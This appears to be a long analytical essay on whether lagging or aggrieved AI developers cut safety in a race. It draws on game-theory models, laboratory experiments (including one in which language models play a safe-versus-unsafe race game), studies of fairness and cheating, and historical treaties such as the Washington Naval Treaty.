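The frontrunner gives up little by pausing because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has more to gain from racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent if the frontrunner pauses. If the frontrunner races, a pause by the laggard lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to 14.6 percent and cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 3 percent. This is why the thresholds in the last row are so high.

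Now suppose C is 3. With W = 0.7, both states pause. With W = 1, the frontrunner still pauses but the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". They use the same W for both states, but each state's thresholds depend only on what that state would lose. A rise in the laggard's expected loss alone is therefore enough to break the pause.

The laggard may also lose money during the pause, a loss that Roussel and colleagues don't include. If pausing cost it an extra 0.05, or one twentieth of the value of a safe win, its threshold at W = 0.7 would rise from 2.19 to 3.08, so it would race at C = 3. A developer that needs revenue from its next model to stay in business could easily be in this position.

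With a smaller gap (Δ = 0.1) and W = 1, both states race if C is 2 and both pause if C is 5. If C is 3, each does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Uncertainty makes pausing easier, because a state then gains less of an advantage by giving up safety. In the table's example, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the laggard's threshold at W = 1 from 3.56 to 1.57.

### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

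Many people who think a pause is hopeless describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from such a game and then disputes its payoffs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. In the starting version of the game, a player gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone.

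They first lower the value of joint racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by AI, misuse and a preventive war. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, since rivals can steal a leader's models or sabotage its data centres, and being first may not bring dominance. Finally, they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which each player prefers restraint if the other holds back but prefers racing if the other races. Katzke and Futerman had already argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind.

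Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ranking of these numbers matters, but the ranking may differ for a lagging developer with a grievance. If exclusion from chips and markets cut the value it gets from joint restraint from 5 to 2.5, it would prefer racing alone, which is worth 3, and would race whatever the leader did. The leader would then race as well, to get 1 instead of 0, even if it had been content to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a developer that races makes others more likely to do so. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

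People who still see a prisoner's dilemma can answer with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In its model, two identical countries choose whether to accelerate. The first to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk. A country that doesn't accelerate has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

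(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating when its rival doesn't. Someone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma must therefore believe that the prize for coming first is large compared with the added risk. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.6. This is less than a loss of 1.8 from the added risk, so joint restraint is stable. If the loser gets nothing, B falls to 0, the left side rises to 2 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

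Abraham and colleagues also consider income earned before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the countries stick to their initial choices, and accelerating brings in an extra 0.1 per round. With B = 2, joint restraint is stable only if c is above 2.5, compared with 1.6 without the extra income.

A philosophy teacher argues in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that how bad it would be to lose to a rival doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the race is a stag hunt whenever the risk of losing control is above 10 percent. This conclusion differs from those of Armstrong, Roussel, Abraham and their colleagues because the post assumes that a joint pause stops the contest and nobody wins. In their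 models, someone can still win when everyone is careful, so a developer that is behind can lose everything while keeping to the rules.

Even in the LessWrong model, a developer that fears losing more needs more assurance that its rival will pause. With the payoffs above and a 20 percent risk of losing control, a player should pause if it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will pause, assuming that losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good. If losing is three times as bad, the player needs at least 62 percent confidence. A developer that is behind and expects to be shut out would therefore want stronger proof that the leader had stopped.

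### What the first defector gains

The first defector's chance of winning depends on how the agreement works. In Aarne and Petrie's model, defecting is worthwhile if that chance is above 74 percent. They compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, devices in AI chips report what the chips are doing, but members can still use the chips for forbidden work. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices block that work. A defector gains little if verification is quick, but much more if it escapes a ruleset that still binds its rivals.

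Suppose a laggard would have a 30 percent chance of winning an open race. With Aarne and Petrie's values, defection is worth 1.35 times the laggard's chance of winning, while keeping an equal agreement is worth 1. Defection is therefore worth only 0.47 if quick detection limits that chance to 35 percent, but 1.08 if a software flaw lets the laggard unlock thousands of chips at once and raises its chance to 80 percent. The ruleset stops ordinary cheating, but it also gives a laggard that finds such a flaw an opportunity it wouldn't have in an open race. Aarne and Petrie think that tampering with chips by hand would be slow, but they can't rule out a flaw that works on many chips at once.

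Even with verification, members keep large amounts of unrestricted compute, which they could turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. The race that followed would be more dangerous, although the prospect of it might discourage defection. If the risk of catastrophe in a race rose from 10 to 30 percent, the first defector would need a 95 percent chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile.

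In this model, a developer that is behind is more willing to join an agreement than the leader is. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects a payoff of 1.08 from a race, compared with 1 from an equal agreement, so it would refuse the agreement unless the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 percent. A laggard with a 20 percent chance expects only 0.27 from a race, so it would accept terms worth little more than a quarter of an equal agreement.

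The leader might also break its side of the bargain. In a draft paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that a leader sometimes can't credibly promise to keep paying a laggard not to race. Sharing technology can work in such cases because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Technology sharing complicates Powell's warning about concessions that add to the recipient's power. It makes the laggard more tempted to break the deal, but it also protects the laggard if the leader does so.

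### The number of firms and their resources

The number of competitors also affects risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's account of the paper, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues has the same reason to race when the frontrunner races.

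Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report results by the number of firms and the resources each has, with no separate result for a firm that is behind. In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because each firm has enough for both speed and safety. In that case, cutting every firm's compute could make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. A ban that forced one firm out could make it less dangerous by reducing the number of competitors.

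Firms in this position may also want stricter rules. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some support industry-wide regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer unhappy about having to race could therefore lobby for limits on all developers.

### Position, enmity and resentment

The models disagree about who takes more risk.

| Model | Who takes more risk | Where a grievance could enter |
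|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The weaker team, but only the winner's risk matters | Enmity |
| Stafford and colleagues | A capable laggard with high enmity | Enmity |
| Roussel and colleagues | The laggard | Winner's advantage |
| Abraham and colleagues | Neither, since the countries are identical | Value of coming second |
| Aarne and Petrie | The leader, when deciding whether to join | Value of the agreement |
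| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | All firms, as their number grows | Resources per firm |

Whether a developer that is far behind keeps racing depends mainly on whether it can cause a disaster without winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues it can't, so a laggard with little chance of winning adds little risk by racing and has no reason to stop. With W = 1, its threshold for joining a pause rises from 2.79 to 3.56 when the gap doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a failed gamble can still end in disaster, so a laggard with little hope of winning gives up. The assumption that a laggard can cause a disaster is probably closer to the truth for AI, since criminals can misuse an AI model that is well behind the best. But a company may care less than a state about harm that falls mostly on other people, and it would then keep gambling for longer.

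The leader's behaviour depends more on what it knows and what it is deciding. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts its own safety when it can see a determined rival close behind. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader confident of winning has the most reason to refuse an agreement. Neither result requires the leader to have a grievance. Laboratory experiments, such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), can test whether people in these positions behave this way.

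None of the models represents resentment of the rules. Enmity and the winner's advantage measure what a developer would lose if a rival won, and the gap measures only the developer's position. The models have no government that writes the rules, so a developer that was furious with its regulator but didn't mind which company won would have an enmity of zero and no reason to give up safety. A grievance changes the predictions only if it changes one of the payoffs or the developer's capability. A chip ban could do both, by convincing the developer that the winner will shut it out and by widening the gap. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the most dangerous ban would be one that convinced the developer it would be shut out without putting it much further behind.

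## What experiments show about falling behind and cutting safety

Race models predict what a developer would do if it always chose the option with the best expected payoff. People often don't, so the prediction that laggards take more risks needs testing on people who are behind. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published such a test in July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them, and 340 finished the task. Each participant played a company racing a rival for technological supremacy.

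### The rules of the race

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, and lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each. Players also earn a few points in each round.

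| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe always earns a player more points in that round, but it raises the chance of a setback at the end of the race. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who loses the race keeps the points from each round.

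Here is a short race with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

| Round | Player A | Player B | A's points | B's points | A's lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Player A wins by 6.5 steps to 6 and has 108.4 points, including the prize. Because A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, A has a 36 percent chance of a setback, which lowers A's expected payoff to 69.4 points. Player B keeps 6.6 points.

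B made a mistake in the last round. Choosing Unsafe would have tied the race and given B 58 points with a 36 percent chance of a setback, or 37.1 on average. A was right to choose Safe, since an unnecessary fourth Unsafe move would have raised the risk of a setback to 48 percent and cut A's expected payoff to 57.1. If B had chosen Unsafe, however, A would have needed to do the same to stay ahead. The player who is behind therefore has more reason to choose Unsafe, and the leader has a reason to match a rival who does. (The players couldn't know that the fifth round would be the last, so their actual decision was harder than this.)

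### What predicted unsafe choices

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time on average. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their two main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the rates of Unsafe play were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. They also expected attitudes to risk to affect how often people chose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain payment to a very uncertain one, but this choice didn't predict how often they played Unsafe.

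The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

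After finding no support for either hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each circumstance raised or lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice. The strongest predictor was the rival's previous move. In the fullest version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival has a coefficient of 0.61. For a player who last chose Safe and would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 percent.

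Some of this association may come from differences between pairs. In another analysis, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). It remains plausible that people copy their rivals. *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following* (Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that seeing others break a rule leads people to break it more often.

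### The evidence on falling behind

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han ran two full versions of the regression, one of which accounts for each player's first move. In that version, being further ahead makes a player less likely to choose Unsafe, with a coefficient of −0.296 per step (p = 0.048). Without the first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and isn't significant (p = 0.113). The planned tests had already failed, and the p-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 in only one of these two reasonable versions, so the result is a reason to run another experiment.

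Both coefficients also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. In other situations, each effect is the coefficient plus the regression's interaction terms.

| Previous round | Effect of each step ahead, with first move | Effect of each step ahead, without first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −0.238 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −0.037 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +0.210 |
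| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +0.249 |

A positive number means that players further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe, so among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction from the title's claim. The effect of position depends on the player's own last move, and this dependence is statistically significant in both versions (p = 0.011 and 0.016). In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations, the coefficient is slightly positive and not significant at the usual threshold.

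These numbers are hard to interpret because nobody was assigned to be behind. Everyone starts level, and an Unsafe move gains half a step more than a Safe one, so a player falls behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival. Cautious people therefore tend to fall behind and then stay cautious, which could make an urge to catch up harder to detect. But retaliation could also be mistaken for an urge to catch up, because a player who is behind has faced a rival who chose Unsafe more often, and may be responding to moves from several rounds earlier.

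For the same reason, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The rules guarantee some difference, so this is weak evidence of how winners think. Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict each participant's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the model's predictive weight and the gap between the players for 14 percent, but the model predicted individual choices only a little better than chance. When they sorted participants by playing style, only 5.6 percent fell into the group they called "reciprocal catch-up", though they describe the grouping as rough.

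Falling behind may still matter. As Fernández Domingos and Han note, earlier experiments on contests found that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low. Their own data are compatible with this, but show more clearly that people respond to what a rival has just done. If AI developers cut safety mainly in retaliation, a leader can calm a race by visibly keeping to its safety commitments. This may not work on a developer that is still far behind and cuts safety mainly because it fears losing.

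The setback rule also limits what we can learn about laggards from the experiment. Only players who win or tie can suffer a setback, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where only the winner can cause a disaster. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can therefore score more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same will tie and can expect 6.8 points over nine rounds. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards will lose by half a step, avoid the risk of a setback and keep 16.6 points. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt many people who had no part in the race.

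Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies spread when they earn more than others. If players reliably copy the more successful strategies, the model predicts that they will choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98 percent at the middle level and 2 percent at the highest. Real participants chose Unsafe more than half the time at every level. The model comes close to their behaviour only when its players choose with a lot of randomness, so it gives little support to any particular account of their motives.

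### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues reported an experiment in which seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played the game against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, and its GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time. The three Google models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, but they varied much more from person to person than most of the models did from run to run.

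The models also responded to different things. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at all three risk levels. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to human participants in how strongly its choices followed the rival's last move, but it chose Unsafe far less often than they did.

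Only the two OpenAI models played in races of three to five players. When the prompt gave it no character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, as a fear of falling behind would produce. When the prompt described the company's executive as inclined to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal arises because frequent Unsafe moves put a player in the lead, which is also a problem in interpreting the human data. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position unless the prompt gave it a character. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model.

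Pham and colleagues also tested whether a language model could follow the game. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But its accuracy fell to 37 percent when identifying the current state of the race, 22 percent when updating that state after a move, and 17 percent when calculating an expected payoff. The seven larger models didn't take this test and might have done well on it, but without their results we can't tell whether their Unsafe moves were a strategy or a mistake.

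Even a model that understood the game would be a poor stand-in for a company. It has no investors to repay and can't go bankrupt, and its choices depend heavily on how the experimenter describes its role. Among the models tested with a range of characters, changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results can help us learn how language models behave in games, but they can't confirm or refute claims about AI companies.

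### Being shut out of a contest

Players in the race experiments may resent their rivals, but they have no obvious grievance about the rules, which are the same for everyone. *Procedural Unfair Wage Differentials and Their Effects on Unethical Behavior* (Grosch and Rau, 2020) tests a situation closer to that of a developer that the rules exclude. In the experiment, 252 students at the University of Göttingen counted zeros in grids of numbers for eight minutes. In every version, half the students earned nothing, a quarter earned €5 and a quarter earned €15, but the versions differed in how they determined who earned which amount.

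- Merit: the researchers ranked all the students and paid the better half.
- Chance: they drew lots for all the payments.
- Exclusion: they drew lots to exclude half the students from pay, then ranked only the others to decide who got €15 and who got €5.

The students knew the procedure before they started. Afterwards, the researchers gave each student six canteen vouchers worth €1 each and paired unpaid students with paid ones. Each student could destroy any number of their partner's vouchers, at no cost and with no gain. Half the time, a computer ignored the student's choice and destroyed a random number, so students could conceal that they had destroyed vouchers out of spite.

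Half of the students who had been excluded destroyed vouchers, compared with 31 percent of those who went unpaid on merit and 29 percent of those who went unpaid by chance. The excluded students destroyed 1.80 vouchers on average and those unpaid on merit destroyed 1.27. Students who went unpaid by chance had also lost out through no fault of their own, yet they were no more destructive than those who had lost on merit. Being excluded from a contest for rewards that was open to others seems to be what angered people. A new developer that can't get a licence because the rules assume a large legal department might feel much the same.

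However, students who had lost on merit were about as destructive as the excluded students when they were paired with someone who had earned €15. Envy of a much richer partner can apparently lead to as much destruction as an unfair procedure. The paid students also hadn't chosen the rules, and others could destroy their vouchers for free. The experiment shows that unfair treatment can make people spiteful, but not that they would give up money to act on that spite, as a company would if it broke an agreement and paid a fine.

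Grosch and Rau then had all the students play a prisoner's dilemma with an unknown partner. If both cooperated, each earned 14 tokens. If the first player cooperated and the second defected, the first earned 7 and the second earned 17. If the first defected, both earned 10. Students cooperated less after the exclusion version, even though the new game treated everyone alike. This result is the closest to defection from a safety agreement, because unfairness in one setting reduced cooperation in another. But the students played only once, so they had no future cooperation to lose.

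Helping lagging developers catch up could remove a grievance and make the rules fairer, but evidence from other contests suggests it could also give developers more reason to obstruct one another. *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action* examines contests in which the organisers weaken stronger competitors to make the outcome closer. Its theoretical model predicts that this can lead contestants to put more effort into sabotage, and data from 19,635 British horse races in 2011 and 2012 support the prediction. The races are field evidence, not a controlled experiment.

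### Losing, cheating and rules

People who lose a contest often decide it was unfair, whether or not it was. In *Losing sense of fairness*, Hansson, Persson and colleagues (2021) had 444 people compete in pairs at a task with 12 easy and 12 difficult items for each player. After learning who had won, some participants were told that both players had faced the same mix, while the others had to guess. Each winner received a bonus of 50 tokens, worth £5, and the loser could take up to 20 of them.

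Losers who knew the contest was fair took 12.78 tokens on average, while those who had to guess whether it was fair took 14.86. The information made no difference to how much winners gave away. Losers who had to guess thought they had been given 54 percent of the difficult items, when the true figure was 50 percent. They felt mildly and mistakenly wronged, and correcting that belief made losers take somewhat less.

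Yet the losers who thought the contest was most unfair didn't take significantly more than the other losers. This counts against the simplest explanation, that losers take more because they feel cheated. People who already want the money may instead use uncertainty about fairness as an excuse. A developer that complains about the rules just before it breaks a commitment could be doing the same. Publishing how a government made its licensing decisions might remove the excuse, but this experiment doesn't show that information would prevent a breach, because its rules allowed participants to take tokens.

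Other studies measure cheating directly. In *Fairness and cheating* (Houser, Vetter and Winter, 2012), one participant first decided how much money to share with another. The participants then tossed a coin in private and could earn more by lying about the result. People who had received little or nothing were more likely to lie, even though the coin toss was unrelated to the earlier decision.

Losing a fair competition has less consistent effects. In a two-round laboratory experiment, Sarah Necker found that losers of the first round cheated more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less. Losers also increased their effort more than winners did. A developer that behaved this way would both defect and race harder. But in a replication of another study, described in the magazine Lab Manager, neither winning nor losing increased cheating. The replication had 259 people play a dice game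 in a laboratory and 275 play a coin-tossing game online. People with a strong sense of fairness cheated less whether they had won or lost.

Many people also break rules without any grievance. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 participants, in which 55 to 70 percent followed an arbitrary rule even though doing so cost them money. The other 30 to 45 percent broke it. If 40 percent of dissatisfied participants broke an agreement, we could conclude little about the effect of dissatisfaction without knowing how many satisfied participants did the same.

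In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman attributes the high rate of compliance partly to people's sincere belief that rules are legitimate. If this is right, people should be less likely to follow a rule they consider unfair, even if the penalty for breaking it stays the same. But an arbitrary rule isn't necessarily unfair, so we can't infer from compliance with an arbitrary rule how much compliance would fall if people thought the rule was unfair.

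### An experiment on unfair rules

The two race experiments vary the risk and measure who falls behind, but they don't vary the fairness of the rules. The studies of unfairness vary how people are treated but include no race or safety agreement. A better test would combine both approaches by starting one player in each pair a full step behind and varying only the reason for the disadvantage.

| Group | Starting position | Reason |
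|---|---|---|
| Level | Equal | None |
| Merit | One player a step behind | That player lost a preliminary test |
| Chance | One player a step behind | That player lost a coin toss |
| Exclusion | One player a step behind | The rules barred that player from the preliminary test |

Because the researchers would assign the starting positions, comparing the level and chance groups would show whether being behind makes people take more risks. The last three groups would face identical payoffs during the race. If players barred from the test behaved differently from players who lost a coin toss, the cause would have to be their view of the procedure. Models that contain only payoffs predict no such difference. Comparing the merit and chance groups would be harder to interpret, since people who lose a test may also be less skilled or less confident.

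Before the race, each player could sign an agreement to choose Unsafe in no more than one round in five. A computer would inspect signatories at random and fine any who had broken the limit. Players who refused to sign could play freely. Players could also pay a small fee to request a review of the starting positions. Researchers could separately count how many disadvantaged players stayed out of the agreement, broke it, took more risks without breaking it, or tried to change the rules. The existing race experiments would record all of these as a single rate of Unsafe play, or not at all.

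The race would be more like AI development if a player who lost could still cause a setback, and if the setback cost both players money. Researchers could then test whether players who are far behind give up, as Stafford and colleagues predict, or keep gambling because they have little left to lose.

The experiment would have to be larger than the 2026 one, which had between 49 and 70 pairs in each group. In Fernández Domingos and Han's data, individual rates of Unsafe play have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so researchers would need about 90 disadvantaged players in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, and about 360 for a difference of 5. Repeating the test with teams that must agree on each move would also be useful, because several people usually have to consent before a company breaks an agreement, and some of them may not share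 the grievance.

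## What treaties, cartels and industry codes show about members who leave

Participants in the laboratory games could lose a few pounds at most. States and companies have left agreements, or cheated on them, with much more at stake. Studies of states test power transition theory most directly, while cartels and industry codes are more like any agreement AI developers might sign.

### Measuring dissatisfaction in studies of war

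Researchers have measured dissatisfaction in very different ways to test whether it adds anything to power parity in predicting war. In *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner treated a challenger as committed to changing the order if its extraordinary military build-up exceeded that of the dominant state. Their sample included major powers competing for first place in the world and some minor powers competing for first place in their regions. War was significantly more likely at parity, and also when the challenger's build-up was larger. This fits the theory, although satisfied states also arm when a rival does.

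Kim and Morrow compared alliances instead. Their measure assumes that a great power is content with the order if it shares the dominant state's allies, and discontented if its allies are different. In their model, a rising state is usually more willing to fight if it places little value on the status quo, minds risk less and expects to lose less in a war. According to Bussmann and Oneal's *Do Hegemons Distribute Private Goods?* (2007), Kim's research with this measure indicates that attitudes to the status quo matter more than the distribution of power. Kim and Morrow also found little evidence that a faster rise makes war more likely.

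Sample (2018) argues in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction* that growth gives a state more power, which may make it want more influence, but also makes it richer, which tends to make it more content. A territorial dispute can also make a state dissatisfied with a particular rival, whatever it thinks of the wider order. Sample tested these ideas on politically relevant pairs of states between 1950 and 2001 and found strong support for them. An AI company might likewise tolerate rules it dislikes as long as its revenue is growing quickly.

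All three studies suggest that dissatisfaction matters, but they may be measuring different things. Gibler and Kang, in *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, found little correlation among the existing indicators, so a state can look dissatisfied on one and satisfied on another. They proposed another measure, the interest rate at which a government can borrow. Greve and Levy object that lenders also charge more when they expect a war, and that satisfied states sometimes fight.

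Bussmann and Oneal tested an earlier step in the theory, that the leading state gives benefits to its friends and denies them to its rivals. If so, states with alliances similar to the leader's should suffer fewer attacks, grow faster and win more of their wars. These states did win more of their defensive wars, but other states were just as likely to attack them, and their economies grew no faster. A state outside the leader's circle may therefore be losing much less than the theory assumes. Similarly, we can't assume that a developer outside the leading companies' partnerships has lost out without checking its sales or its access to chips.

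Dory (2020), in *Satisfaction and State (Mis)Behavior*, points out that measures of satisfaction based on alliances can't explain wars between allies, such as the one between Austria and Prussia in 1866. Dory instead judges satisfaction by how states behave towards international organisations, and finds that this measure helps predict which states start conflicts. The dissertation also examines when dissatisfied states set up their own organisations, such as the New Development Bank founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. A developer could similarly sponsor a rival safety standard with terms that suit it better.

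*Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009) used more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001 and found that the dissatisfied, or revisionist, state usually didn't provoke the war. This fits Levy's argument that a declining leader has reason to strike early. Unlike Kim and Morrow, Fogg found that faster shifts in power made war more likely. Fogg's regressions relied on power and on how much the two states mattered to each other, so they provide little evidence about how dissatisfied the rising states were.

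### Status and opportunity in Japan

Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* uses a data set of wars since 1648 to argue that rising and dominant powers have more often gone to war over their standing than over security or material gain. Lebow thinks the same data give no support to power transition theory. Greve and Levy disagree, arguing that a state's concern for its standing can supply the dissatisfaction the theory requires. Their case study of Japan compares three crises over Korea to see what changed while the grievance remained.

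Yamagata Aritomo, one of Japan's military leaders, opposed war in 1873 because the army wasn't ready, and thought it premature to join France against China in 1884. In 1894 he saw no remaining practical objection and led the army to war. In the meantime Japan had introduced conscription, modelled its army on Prussia's and its navy on Britain's, and raised military spending to more than 30 percent of the government's budget. China had more soldiers, but they belonged to regional armies that the central government kept weak because it feared rebellion. Greve and Levy consider economic output alone too narrow a measure of power, and they judge that the two countries were at parity partly on the basis of these differences.

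Japan had first tried to change the rules peacefully. A large diplomatic mission toured the United States and Europe in 1871–73 but failed to open talks on revising the unequal treaties, and further attempts in the 1870s and 1880s also failed. Japanese politicians disagreed about whether to gain equal status through diplomacy or conquest. Greve and Levy find that the supporters of war won mainly because those who favored diplomacy changed their minds, as reform in Korea stalled and victory over China began to look likely. Japan already had the same grievance in 1873, so the grievance alone does not explain when it went to war.

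The grievance also doesn't explain why Japan attacked China, since Western countries had imposed the treaties. Japan attacked partly because its leaders believed that controlling Korea would prove to the West that Japan was a great power. A developer that resents an export-control office might similarly cooperate less with other developers under their agreement, even though they had no part in the office's decisions. Students in Grosch and Rau's study behaved somewhat like this, cooperating less with strangers after an unfair pay procedure.

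Historians also give material reasons for the war. Japan feared that Russia or China would use Korea as a base against it, and it wanted Korean food and markets. These interests, like the grievance, lasted through all three crises, so the comparison shows more clearly that military strength mattered than that status did.

Greve and Levy also suggest why a rising state might gamble. People tend to take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. If the leaders of a rising state compare its position with the one they think it deserves, they may experience the shortfall as a loss even while the state is growing stronger. Greve and Levy do not test this hypothesis.

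### The ratio that Japan resented

Forty years after that war, Japan openly left the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, following its withdrawal procedure. The treaty had ended a race in battleships among Japan, the United States and Britain. Before then, Japan had been spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 10:10:6. France and Italy also signed, with limits of 175,000 tons each.

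Japanese naval planners had wanted a ratio of 7 to America's 10, instead of 6. They believed an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defending one. The American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of Japan's with a ratio of 6, but only 1.43 times with a ratio of 7. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted the lower ratio because an unlimited race against a much richer country would have left Japan worse off. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications to most of their possessions in the western Pacific.

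The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships.

| Type of ship | American limit (tons) | Japanese limit (tons) | Japan's share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships (1922) | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
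| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's total for the ship types added in 1930 was just under 70 percent of the American total, but the treaty's opponents in the navy attacked the 60 percent limit on heavy cruisers. In November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. Hamaguchi died the following year. By 1934 the navy had forced many of the officers who supported the treaties to retire.

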